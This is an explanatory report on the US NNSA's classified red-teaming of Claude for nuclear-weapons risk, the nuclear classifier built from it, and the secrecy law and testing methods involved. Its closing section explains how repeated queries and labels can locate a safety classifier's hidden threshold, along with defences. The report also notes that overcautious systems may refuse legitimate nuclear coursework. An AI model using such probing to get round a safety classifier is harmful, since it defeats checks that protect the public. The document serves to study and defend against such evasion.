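# Nuclear-Risk Testing of AI Models with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and the Classifier That Came of It

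## Why an AI company cannot assess nuclear-weapons risk alone

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes answers to questions. Sixteen months after the testing began, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier they had developed together through that work. The classifier is a second AI system that labels nuclear-related conversations between Claude and its users as concerning or benign.

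An AI company's own staff can test a model for many dangerous abilities. If a model writes a computer virus, an engineer can run the code on an isolated machine and see whether it works. Nobody at a software company can test a bomb design, and the people who know enough to judge one hold secrets they are not allowed to share. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the partnership as necessary, but US secrecy law supports its claim.

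### NNSA and Restricted Data

NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy (DOE), with its own administrator. Its main job, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), is to maintain the national stockpile of nuclear weapons. It also works to prevent the spread of such weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke about the tests when they became public, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Smith described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" to support this kind of evaluation. This is plausible, because people who maintain warheads know what works and can therefore recognize a correct answer, whether it comes from a person or an AI model.

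The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954, limits what people who know about nuclear weapons may say about them. The Act created a legal category of information called Restricted Data. The 1954 definition, which DOE repeats in its glossary entry *Restricted Data*, covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines "design" broadly to cover blueprints, the information in them and the research data behind that information, so written text can count as well as drawings.

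Under the executive order that governs ordinary national security information, a fact stays unclassified until an authorized official determines that it needs protection. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, calls such information "born classified". Even a professor or a company with no government contract can originate Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act then limits whom they may tell. Ordinary secrets can also be declassified automatically on a set date, but DOE's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data* (2010) lists Restricted Data as exempt from this.

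DOE applies the doctrine to private parties with more restraint than the phrase suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then notify the public. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the first decision under this procedure came in June 2001 and concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. As of the early 2000s, when that history appeared, the government had gone to court only once over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. That was in 1979, when it won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case once essentially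 the same information had appeared elsewhere.

An AI company whose model produced a correct weapons detail would not necessarily be holding something that DOE had formally classified, but its legal position would be unclear. The regulation defines information as facts, data or knowledge, apart from the medium that holds them, and does not distinguish between information written by a person and information written by a program.

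Lawful access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a need to know the particular matter. Congress wrote the clearance requirement into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. DOE grants private firms permits to see some Restricted Data, but the permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) exclude Top Secret information and anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, which is the material an AI tester would need. Government contractors with cleared staff can see more.

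Computers also need approval to process Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud system with enterprise-wide authorization to do so at the Secret level until June 2026. The agency built it with Amazon Web Services for its own laboratories, plants and sites. A commercial data center that serves the public has no such authorization, and NNSA had to test Claude in a Top Secret environment.

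### Judging an answer without a clearance

Suppose an Anthropic employee without a clearance asks Claude something that a weapons builder might ask, and Claude gives a confident answer. The confidence doesn't show that the answer is correct, because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. The employee can compare the answer with published books and papers. If it matches them, Claude has repeated public information, and the remaining worry is that it has saved someone the trouble of searching. A correct answer would matter most if it went beyond what is published, but then the employee would have nothing to compare it with.

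Finding a model's answer in public sources does not show that the information is unclassified, because under the Code of Federal Regulations an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify anything. A model trained on public web pages could in principle repeat a detail that is still Restricted Data, and neither its developer nor its users would have any way to know.

The tester could ask someone with access to Restricted Data, but that person is limited in what they may say. They must not confirm or expand upon the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because their comment can do more damage than the publication did. That rule covers published material, but the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data to unauthorized people has much the same effect for a private test transcript. Even telling the tester that an answer is wrong gives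 away information, because someone who can put twenty guesses to an expert and hear yes or no each time can close in on a secret that the expert never states.

Hiring people with clearances would not be enough. They could recognize a dangerous answer, but, like government officials, they could not explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model and build its safeguards. Without usable assessments of the model's answers, the company may mistake fluent nonsense for a threat and restrict a harmless model, or it may dismiss a correct answer as nonsense.

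Anthropic has its own reason to withhold information: users' conversations are the best evidence of how people use Claude for nuclear questions, and the company has a duty to protect them. Passing them to NNSA would let a weapons agency read the questions of students, patients and engineers who had done nothing wrong. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a company spokesperson cited privacy as the reason Anthropic generated its test prompts instead of taking them from users. Because the agency could not share the knowledge needed to judge the conversations and the company would not share the conversations themselves, the partners came to rely on a shareable list of nuclear risk indicators and on invented examples.

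### Dual use

Having a model refuse every nuclear question to avoid the difficulty of assessing risk would block many legitimate questions, because nuclear knowledge is dual-use, serving both civilian and military ends. Students of reactor physics learn how neutrons sustain a chain reaction, which weapons also depend on. Hospitals use radioactive isotopes for scans and cancer treatment, so patients and doctors ask how radioactive materials are made and what they do to the body. Anthropic names nuclear engineering coursework as something an overcautious system might refuse.

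When Congress wrote the first Atomic Energy Act, it tried to separate harmless nuclear information from dangerous nuclear information, then gave up. The first draft, from December 1945, left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the witness W. H. Davis told the Senate committee that in his experience the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final law controlled nearly all of this information. Congress loosened the controls in the 1954 Act so that industry could build power reactors, though it knew the military risk.

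DOE's current rules separate open information from Restricted Data mostly by level of detail. The Code of Federal Regulations lists subjects that DOE presumes to be open, including basic physics, medicine, civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment technology) and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced. It also lists subjects that DOE presumes to be Restricted Data, such as detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Officials may depart from these presumptions in a given case.

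A filter that looked for words such as "plutonium" could not draw that line, because the word appears on both sides of it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a provider can also find it hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. The two may well begin with the same question, so a useful safeguard has to weigh the whole conversation.

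### How to measure a classifier

A classifier sorts items into categories. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier, which labels each conversation as concerning or benign, to an email spam filter. The measures of its performance are based on the assumption that every conversation really is one or the other, so there are four possible combinations of label and actual category.

| | Conversation is truly concerning | Conversation is truly benign |
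|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | True positive: a correct catch | False positive: a false alarm |
| Classifier does not flag it | False negative: a miss | True negative: correctly left alone |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The detection rate is the share of truly concerning conversations that the classifier flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
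- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning: true positives divided by all flags.
- The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly concerning before the classifier flags anything.

False positives and missed detections are easy to mix up. In its report on the August 2025 announcement, Axios first described a figure of 5.2% as benign conversations that the tool had mislabeled as harmful. It later corrected this to harmful conversations that the tool had mislabeled as benign. The tool detected the other 94.8% of harmful conversations.

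The base rate deserves the most care, because precision depends on it while the detection and false-positive rates do not. Written as a formula:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of concerning conversations and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. On a test set of 100 concerning and 100 benign conversations, it would make 90 correct catches and raise one false alarm, for a precision of about 99%. If only ten of 100,000 conversations were concerning, the same classifier would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 benign ones. Its precision would fall below 1%, and a reviewer would open more than a hundred benign conversations for every concerning one.

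The classifier is the same in live use as in a balanced test, but concerning conversations are rarer. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations with AI systems as rare, and the concerning ones must be rarer still. A good score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms reviewers will face in live use. Even a very small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches, and showing that the rate is small enough takes a great many benign test examples.

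### Dates of the partnership

- April 2024: NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios.
- October 2024: President Biden issued a memorandum calling on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.
- November 2024: Anthropic made the NNSA tests public.
- February 2025: the pilot program, by then extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to end.
- 21 August 2025: Anthropic announced the classifier, already running on part of Claude's traffic.
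- 27 February 2026: President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Ma reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026).
- 6 March 2026: Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.
- 27 August 2026: a federal district judge ruled for Anthropic. A second challenge was still before an appeals court in early September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

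## How Claude was tested in a Top Secret environment

A tester who asks a model about a secret detail of a bomb may reveal it in the question, so NNSA staff could not use the public version of Claude. They needed a copy on a system where they could enter classified information. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services, and NNSA then tested the model in a Top Secret environment. When Axios reported the testing in November 2024, Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, at that level of classification.

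### The pilot program

The exercise was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output. NNSA staff looked for ways that people could misuse Claude, for instance to develop weapons. Wendin Smith of NNSA said the tests concerned outputs that could represent "nuclear or radiological risks". A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and is much easier to build, so a model that isn't capable enough to help with a nuclear bomb might still help with a radiological weapon.

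NNSA's experts could judge Claude's answers against what they knew, but they passed little of this on to Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, states that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic uses this feedback to develop safeguards with the agency.

The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the pilot was to run through February 2025 so that NNSA could red-team that model too. Axios described the government's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as still under way five months after its release, so their results could not have delayed it. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a separate government body, test their models for national security risks before release.

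The work continued after the pilot. In its 2025 post on the classifier, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude for a year before they and Anthropic began developing safeguards. A full year from April 2024 would run past the pilot's planned end. Anthropic added that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, but did not name the successors to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the agency had tested.

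Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. The post gives April 2024, which is also when Axios dates the first tests. The Opus 4 system card dates a "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. The two sides probably reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, but this is an inference from the dates.

Accounts of the purpose vary as well. In 2024 Anthropic presented the tests as a check that Claude did not share dangerous information. In August 2025 Axios described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which is closer to preparing a product for a customer. Both descriptions may be true. A week before the tests became public, Anthropic launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. A model that already ran in a Top Secret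 setting would have been easier to sell to those agencies. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence about the tests from someone other than Anthropic, though it does not discredit them.

### What remained secret

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the findings, the prompts, the scoring method or the number of testers, and neither has said whether NNSA tested Claude with its safeguards switched off. In November 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. If Anthropic received only high-level metrics, it had little to share that would help another laboratory repeat the work.

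Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. A list of the questions that NNSA considers most revealing, or of those that Claude answered correctly, would help a weapons builder. But publishing the number of testers, their hours and the model version would reveal nothing about weapons. Anthropic publishes such facts about its biological tests, though it withholds some thresholds and results that it considers sensitive.

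Anthropic also learns less from the nuclear tests than from biological ones. When Claude fails a long biological task, the company's staff can read the transcript to see whether the model lost track of a long chain of reasoning, lacked a piece of biological knowledge or used its software tools badly. A single nuclear score would not let them distinguish these causes. A low score could mean that Claude didn't know the answers, or that it knew them and refused to give them. If it refused, someone who got around the refusals could still obtain the information. NNSA could explain in its guidance which of these happened, but nobody outside the partnership knows whether it does.

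### Nuclear risk in Claude's system cards

System cards are the main public source on the tests that followed the pilot. Anthropic organizes part of each card around its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests models for catastrophic risks and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic used the same thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, the lower threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The higher threshold was the ability to substantially help a state program with moderate resources.

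Although the thresholds covered four types of weapon, Anthropic's own testing concentrated on biology, especially pandemic-scale risks, and it relied on partners for the rest. The Opus 4 card has about a dozen pages on biological tests and one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, which gives no score or verdict. Anthropic states there that it runs no internal evaluations of these risks, that NNSA evaluates its models, and that it does not publish the results.

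Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. The evidence it described mostly concerned biology, such as better performance on tasks about acquiring viruses. Anthropic did not say whether NNSA's results influenced the decision.

The paragraph hardly changed over the following months. Anthropic revised the Opus 4 card in September 2025, shortly after the classifier was announced, and the revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), has the same nuclear passage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, has it too, with one unnecessary word removed. The repetition suggests that Anthropic carried over standard text from one card to the next. It is good evidence that the partnership continued, but weak evidence that NNSA tested each new model before release, or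 at all.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold, which it called CBRN-4 after the four types of weapon. But it explained the threshold as raising a second-tier state bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one, and the evidence it discussed came from biology. The card contains no evidence about nuclear weapons, though a reader could easily take the conclusion as a finding about them. Anthropic also admitted that its understanding of the relevant actors and capabilities was limited, "partly because of information access restrictions".

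Anthropic changed how it reports on these weapons during 2026. In February, its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organization GovAI, describes the new policy's weapons thresholds as chemical and biological. Anthropic's abbreviation changed accordingly from CBRN to CB, and "CB-1" appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9.

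By September, the separate section on nuclear risk was gone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic (2026) reported findings on chemical and biological weapons, but no nuclear findings, in its October 2 summaries for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

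The new policy took effect three days before President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the order did not cause the policy change. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic organizes this part of its cards around the policy's thresholds, and nuclear weapons were no longer covered there once the thresholds changed. The missing section doesn't prove that NNSA stopped testing Claude, but it leaves the public with less information than in 2025, when Anthropic at least confirmed with each major card that the arrangement existed.

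### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, would not be impressed if NNSA's experts questioned Claude for a year and found nothing dangerous. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets.

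Her argument is about the classifier, but it also applies to the tests. A model that has never seen sensitive material may pass even a poor test for it. The testers would then have learned that this model lacked the knowledge, but not whether their questions would expose a model that had it.

Probability theory makes the point more exact. Call a result clean if the testers find nothing dangerous. Then:

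odds that the model is dangerous after a clean result = odds before the test × (chance that a dangerous model gets a clean result ÷ chance that a harmless model gets one)

An expert might put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% before the test. If a harmless model always gets a clean result and the questions would expose a dangerous one nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 2%. If the questions would expose a dangerous model only two times in ten, the estimate falls only to about 17%, though the published result would be the same. An expert who knows the model never saw anything sensitive might instead start from 1%. A clean result on the poor questions would then leave the estimate below 1%, but nearly all of that confidence would come from knowing the training data rather than from the test.

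So Khlaaf's logic holds if, as she assumes, dangerous help consists of secrets and Claude has none. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and data it generated itself. Its web crawler does not open password-protected pages. Nothing in that description suggests that Anthropic trained the model on classified documents, but outsiders cannot check the non-public data, and the crawler could have picked up a leaked detail from a public page.

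The larger weakness is the assumption that only secrets are dangerous. For comparison, in one of Anthropic's biological trials for the Opus 4 card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Much of Claude's training text came from the same public internet that the first group could search, but the model still helped people, presumably by finding, explaining and combining information faster than they could.

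This doesn't settle the nuclear case. The participants only wrote plans, and all of them made critical errors. A nuclear weapon also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which explanations can't supply. More recent tests also partly support Khlaaf. Experts who red-teamed Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons for the September 2026 card found it very reliable for reviewing literature, but it rarely had new ideas. It made order-of-magnitude scaling errors and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. If it has the same weaknesses in nuclear matters, it is much more likely to organize public knowledge for a novice than to work out a secret. That help could still matter, and a test that looked only for secrets would miss it.

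Anthropic justifies the work more by future models than by present ones. When it announced the classifier, it argued that developers need to watch whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable. On this view, repeated testing is valuable because it can show when results change, even if the current result is clean. This reasonably answers the charge that testing is pointless, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about the questions themselves, because questions that can't detect dangerous knowledge would keep producing clean results even if models acquired it.

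It is also unknown whether Claude gave worrying answers during the tests. Anthropic wrote that the red-teaming informed the list of nuclear risk indicators that NNSA later gave the company, which could mean that Claude had produced such answers on those topics. NNSA could equally have drawn up much of the list from what it already knew about weapons.

### Conditions for an informative result

A clean result would be more convincing if outsiders knew that the test could have found a problem. Anthropic describes its biological evaluations in much more detail, and they give some idea of what it would take to show this.

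NNSA would need to have tested a version of Claude that does not refuse, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests and a refusal hides what the model can do. Anthropic often uses a version without that training, which it calls "helpful-only", for this kind of testing. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning both the helpful-only and the ordinary versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 about biological weapons. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals could lower scores in red-teaming, in trials with human participants and in some automated tests. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused dangerous tasks or did less well on them than it could.

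The public descriptions of the NNSA tests don't make clear whether they used the ordinary version of Claude or a helpful-only version without refusals. Axios wrote that the aim was to make sure Claude "wasn't sharing" dangerous information, which suggests the ordinary version. Smith spoke of testing AI's "ability to generate" risky outputs, which suggests an interest in what the model could do without refusals. An outsider needs to know which version produced a given result. The ordinary version shows how the product behaves for most users, while the helpful-only version shows what someone might extract after defeating the safeguards. Ideally NNSA would test both, since removing the safeguards does not always raise the score. On one long virology task, the ordinary versions of the Claude 4 models did better than the helpful-only ones.

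The testers would also need to draw out the model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A single question and answer is a poor measure of what a determined user could achieve in a week. In its biological tests, Anthropic gives Claude search and research tools, lets it reason at length, studies its failures and rewrites the prompts to overcome them. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran the automated tests on several versions of the model and reported the highest score. NNSA's weapons experts may know less about elicitation than Anthropic's staff do. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the public internet, so a model tested there may lack the web search that an ordinary user has.

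A positive control would answer Khlaaf's doubt most directly. Medical laboratories use one when they check a test on a sample known to contain the disease. Inside the Top Secret environment, NNSA could give one copy of Claude sensitive documents to consult and leave another copy unchanged. Testers would then question both without knowing which was which. If they flagged only the copy with the documents, the other copy's clean result would be informative, because the same questions had detected dangerous knowledge in the first. Only a body like NNSA could run this check, and it could publish the outcome without revealing any of the questions.

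Human experts can also help check a test, because one that experts pass and novices fail can at least detect expertise. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and three groups answered them: people with science degrees, with degrees in the field, and with doctorates in it. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, below Anthropic's threshold of 27, but Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

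Graders can disagree widely. Three chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from zero to four. Two judged it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. If NNSA had sent Anthropic only the average of ratings like these, the company would have seen a middling score that none of the experts gave. A high-level metric can hide such disagreement unless it comes with the number of graders and the spread of their ratings.

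Another condition is a comparison with what people can find without the model. This comparison is used to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other sources. On the chemistry experts' scale, zero stands for no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. In the bioweapons planning trial, the internet group scored 25% and the group using Claude scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5. Without the internet group, Anthropic could not have told how much of the 63% came from Claude. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It still considered Claude Opus 4 too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

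A nuclear version of this trial would be hard to run. A good enough plan could contain Restricted Data, so a company could not safely collect or grade such plans. NNSA could, but the participants would need clearances, and people with clearances at a nuclear weapons agency don't represent novices well. The agency might have to recruit cleared staff from unrelated jobs. An easier method would be to have experts rate a mix of answers from Claude and answers someone had compiled from a web search, without knowing the source of each.

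All of these measurements depend on a stated risk model, an account of who might misuse Claude, what they already have and which step Claude would help them with. Claude could be useless to a student with no access to nuclear material, yet useful to a government with its own enrichment plant because it saves a trained engineer some time. The thresholds in the 2025 cards separated individuals from state programs, but Anthropic spelled out the steps for biology and published no nuclear equivalent. NNSA may well have a detailed risk model, but as long as it stays secret, outsiders can't tell which of these actors a clean result is supposed to cover.

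Even careful tests go out of date as new models are released. The two models that NNSA is known to have tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its strongest model would significantly help a person with basic training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By October 2026, it treated even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, as able to give such help with known chemical and biological weapons.

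## Turning secret findings into a list a company may hold

NNSA's testers could recognize a dangerous answer from Claude, but secrecy law kept them from telling Anthropic why it was dangerous. The agency could, however, give Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation may be about weapons development. Anthropic describes the list as controlled but not classified, meaning that its circulation is limited but employees don't need a security clearance to use it. Neither partner has published the list, its length or any item on it.

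### From the tests to the labels

The process starts with the Top Secret tests, from which Anthropic gets only high-level metrics and guidance. According to Anthropic, NNSA then used its red-teaming results to write a list of indicators at a classification level that allowed it to share the list. Anthropic learns what to look for, while NNSA can keep secret the reason for each item and any exact fact the item protects. For example, an expert who knows that a particular value matters can write down only the general subject in which it comes up.

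The Department of Energy (DOE) had already published a similar list, the *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), for officials who review government files before release. It contains technical terms, site names and the names of people who worked in the nuclear program. DOE tells readers that the book "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". An official who finds the terms in a relevant context passes the document to a qualified reviewer, so officials can do the first sorting without knowing any secrets. Anthropic's classifier does much the same sorting, but Anthropic does not pass its users' conversations to NNSA for an expert opinion.

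Examples are important because a list of topics leaves a lot to interpretation. NNSA supplied example prompts showing how a concerning question might read, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test conversations. The agency has to write such examples carefully, since a well-informed question can reveal part of its answer. In 1978 the journalist Howard Morland persuaded a member of Congress to send DOE some questions about plutonium production, and DOE responded by classifying the questions.

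In the last step, Anthropic runs the invented conversations through the classifier and sends NNSA the results. The agency confirms or corrects the labels without having to explain why any were wrong. Anthropic then adjusts the classifier and repeats the cycle. NNSA does not see any user's conversations during this process.

For this to be safe, a label has to depend on what a conversation is about, not on whether its technical details are correct. Suppose two test conversations differ only in one number, which is right in the first and wrong in the second. If NNSA labeled the first concerning and the second benign, it would confirm the correct number, so both conversations need the same label.

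### What a broad indicator costs

An indicator can cover a secret without revealing it. Suppose a cheesemaker's secret is that it first washes the rind on day 19 of ripening. An outside firm handles the cheesemaker's email and must flag messages from people trying to copy the cheese, but the cheesemaker does not want to tell the firm the secret.

It could ask the firm to flag any message about washing a rind on days 18 to 20, but anyone who read that instruction would know the secret to within a day. If it instead asked the firm to flag messages about washing at any time in the first 60 days, the firm would catch the same copiers and learn nothing, because everyone in the trade already knows that the first washing happens in that period.

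A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The broader instruction also catches more hobbyists. If ten innocent messages a month ask about each of the 60 days, the cheesemaker has the following choice.

| Days covered by the instruction | Innocent messages flagged per month | Information revealed about the secret day |
|---|---|---|
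| 1 to 60 | 600 | none |
| 10 to 39 | 300 | 1 bit |
| 16 to 30 | 150 | 2 bits |
| 18 to 20 | 30 | about 4.3 bits |

Each time the cheesemaker halves the range, it halves the false alarms and gives away one more bit of information. The figures assume that a reader considers every day within the range equally likely. If the cheesemaker always put its secret in the middle of the range, a reader could find it by taking the midpoint.

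DOE itself uses broad ranges to protect exact numbers. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials presume that the yields (explosive energy) of nuclear weapons are Restricted Data, but that the yield range of a US nuclear test, such as "less than 20 kilotons", is unclassified. A standard range like this is safer than one drawn around a particular test, because its midpoint gives no hint of the exact value.

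The cheesemaker can also reduce false alarms without narrowing the range. Since a hobbyist usually asks about one step and someone copying the cheese needs the whole recipe, the firm could flag only people who ask about washing together with several other steps. This would reveal nothing about day 19. NNSA's indicators may well work partly this way, since they are meant to separate weapons development from discussions of energy, medicine and policy. If so, the classifier's output has to depend on how the parts of a conversation fit together.

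### What the list itself reveals

Nuclear engineering has thousands of subjects, so someone who stole even a list of broad topics would learn which ones the weapons experts think are important.

The Department of Energy guards against this kind of hint in the rules for its own staff. Its *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) covers secrets that have already appeared in print or online. It defines a comment as anything that would help a person without authorized access find the secret information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Employees may collect published papers on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but not only the papers that contain secrets, because the selection would show where the secrets are.

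By the same logic, an indicator list is safer if some of its items matter little, but each of those items would also cause false alarms. It is unknown whether NNSA's list contains any.

An official who answers most questions but says "no comment" to the sensitive ones also soon reveals which ones are sensitive. DOE therefore advises its staff to consider giving a standard reply to all questions on a classified subject. An AI model that talked freely about reactor physics but refused to discuss one narrow point would have the same problem. A classifier that flags a conversation for later review, without any visible effect, reveals less to the user.

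The no-comment policy still allows NNSA to work with Anthropic. DOE staff may discuss a classified subject as part of their official duties if they know the specific information they give is unclassified. NNSA presumably wrote the indicators and checked the labels within this limit, though neither partner has explained the legal basis.

Checking each item separately would not be enough, because harmless items can become sensitive in combination. eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* describes two ways this can happen. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts together make a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large number of unclassified pieces become worth classifying because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. Officials never mark individual passages of such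 a compilation as secret, because it is classified as a whole, so an editor can't make it safe by removing one paragraph.

Experts select the items on an indicator list, so this rule could well apply to it. A longer and more precise list would make a better classifier but would also be closer to a classified compilation. The same concern applies to the hundreds of labeled test conversations and to successive versions of the list. If NNSA added three items after testing a new model, someone who compared the two versions could guess what the testers had found.

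Federal rules help explain why an unclassified list might still need protection. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires agencies to limit even unclassified material to people with a need to know if it contains topics from the Department of Energy's classification guides, which specify what information in a given field is secret. The department's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* explains that Congress created a separate category for sensitive but unclassified nuclear information in 1982. That category's name resembles Anthropic's description of the list, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said which rules apply to it.

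### How labels can trace a boundary

A label of concerning or benign carries at most one bit of information. Many labels together can reveal much more.

Imagine a scale from 0 to 1, with harmless questions near 0 and dangerous ones near 1. The classifier flags everything above a hidden threshold, which in this example is 0.62. Someone looking for the threshold first asks a question at 0.5. The label is benign, so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 1. A question at 0.75 is flagged, which leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.75. A question at 0.625 is also flagged, and the range shrinks to 0.5 to 0.625. Each answer halves what remains:

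width of the remaining range after n answers = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ

After ten answers the width is 1/1,024, so the person has located the threshold to within 1/1000.

The method is fast because each question depends on the previous answer. If all the questions had to be submitted at once, it would take 999 evenly spaced ones to get the same precision. Two batches of 31 would be enough, because the first narrows the range to 1/32 of its original size and the second divides that by 32 again. The number of rounds therefore matters as well as the number of questions. Anthropic and NNSA worked in repeated rounds, and FedScoop reported that they used more than 300 invented prompts. Anthropic had no reason to hunt for secrets, but anyone who obtained the full record of prompts and corrections could study it to find them.

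That record probably contains far less than one bit per label, because an expected answer carries little information. If Anthropic could predict NNSA's label with 95% confidence, each label would carry about 0.29 bits on average, and 300 labels about 86 bits. Most of that information would come from the few cases in which NNSA disagreed. Those cases are also the most useful for improving the classifier, so the partners cannot get the full benefit of NNSA's knowledge without taking on some of the risk.

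Real conversations are also harder to map than a line from 0 to 1, because they differ in many ways at once and a small change of wording can change the label for reasons unrelated to weapons. But a determined person would only need to map the part of the boundary near the subject they cared about.

Members of the public could try the same thing on the live system if a flag had an effect that they could see. Anthropic can make this harder in several ways:

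- **Hide the scores.** A classifier usually calculates a number before it gives a label. A person who could see the number rise and fall would need fewer questions. If it showed the exact distance from the threshold, one question would be enough.
- **Limit repeated queries.** The company can restrict how often an account may ask similar questions and look for long runs of them. Someone with many accounts could get around a simple limit.
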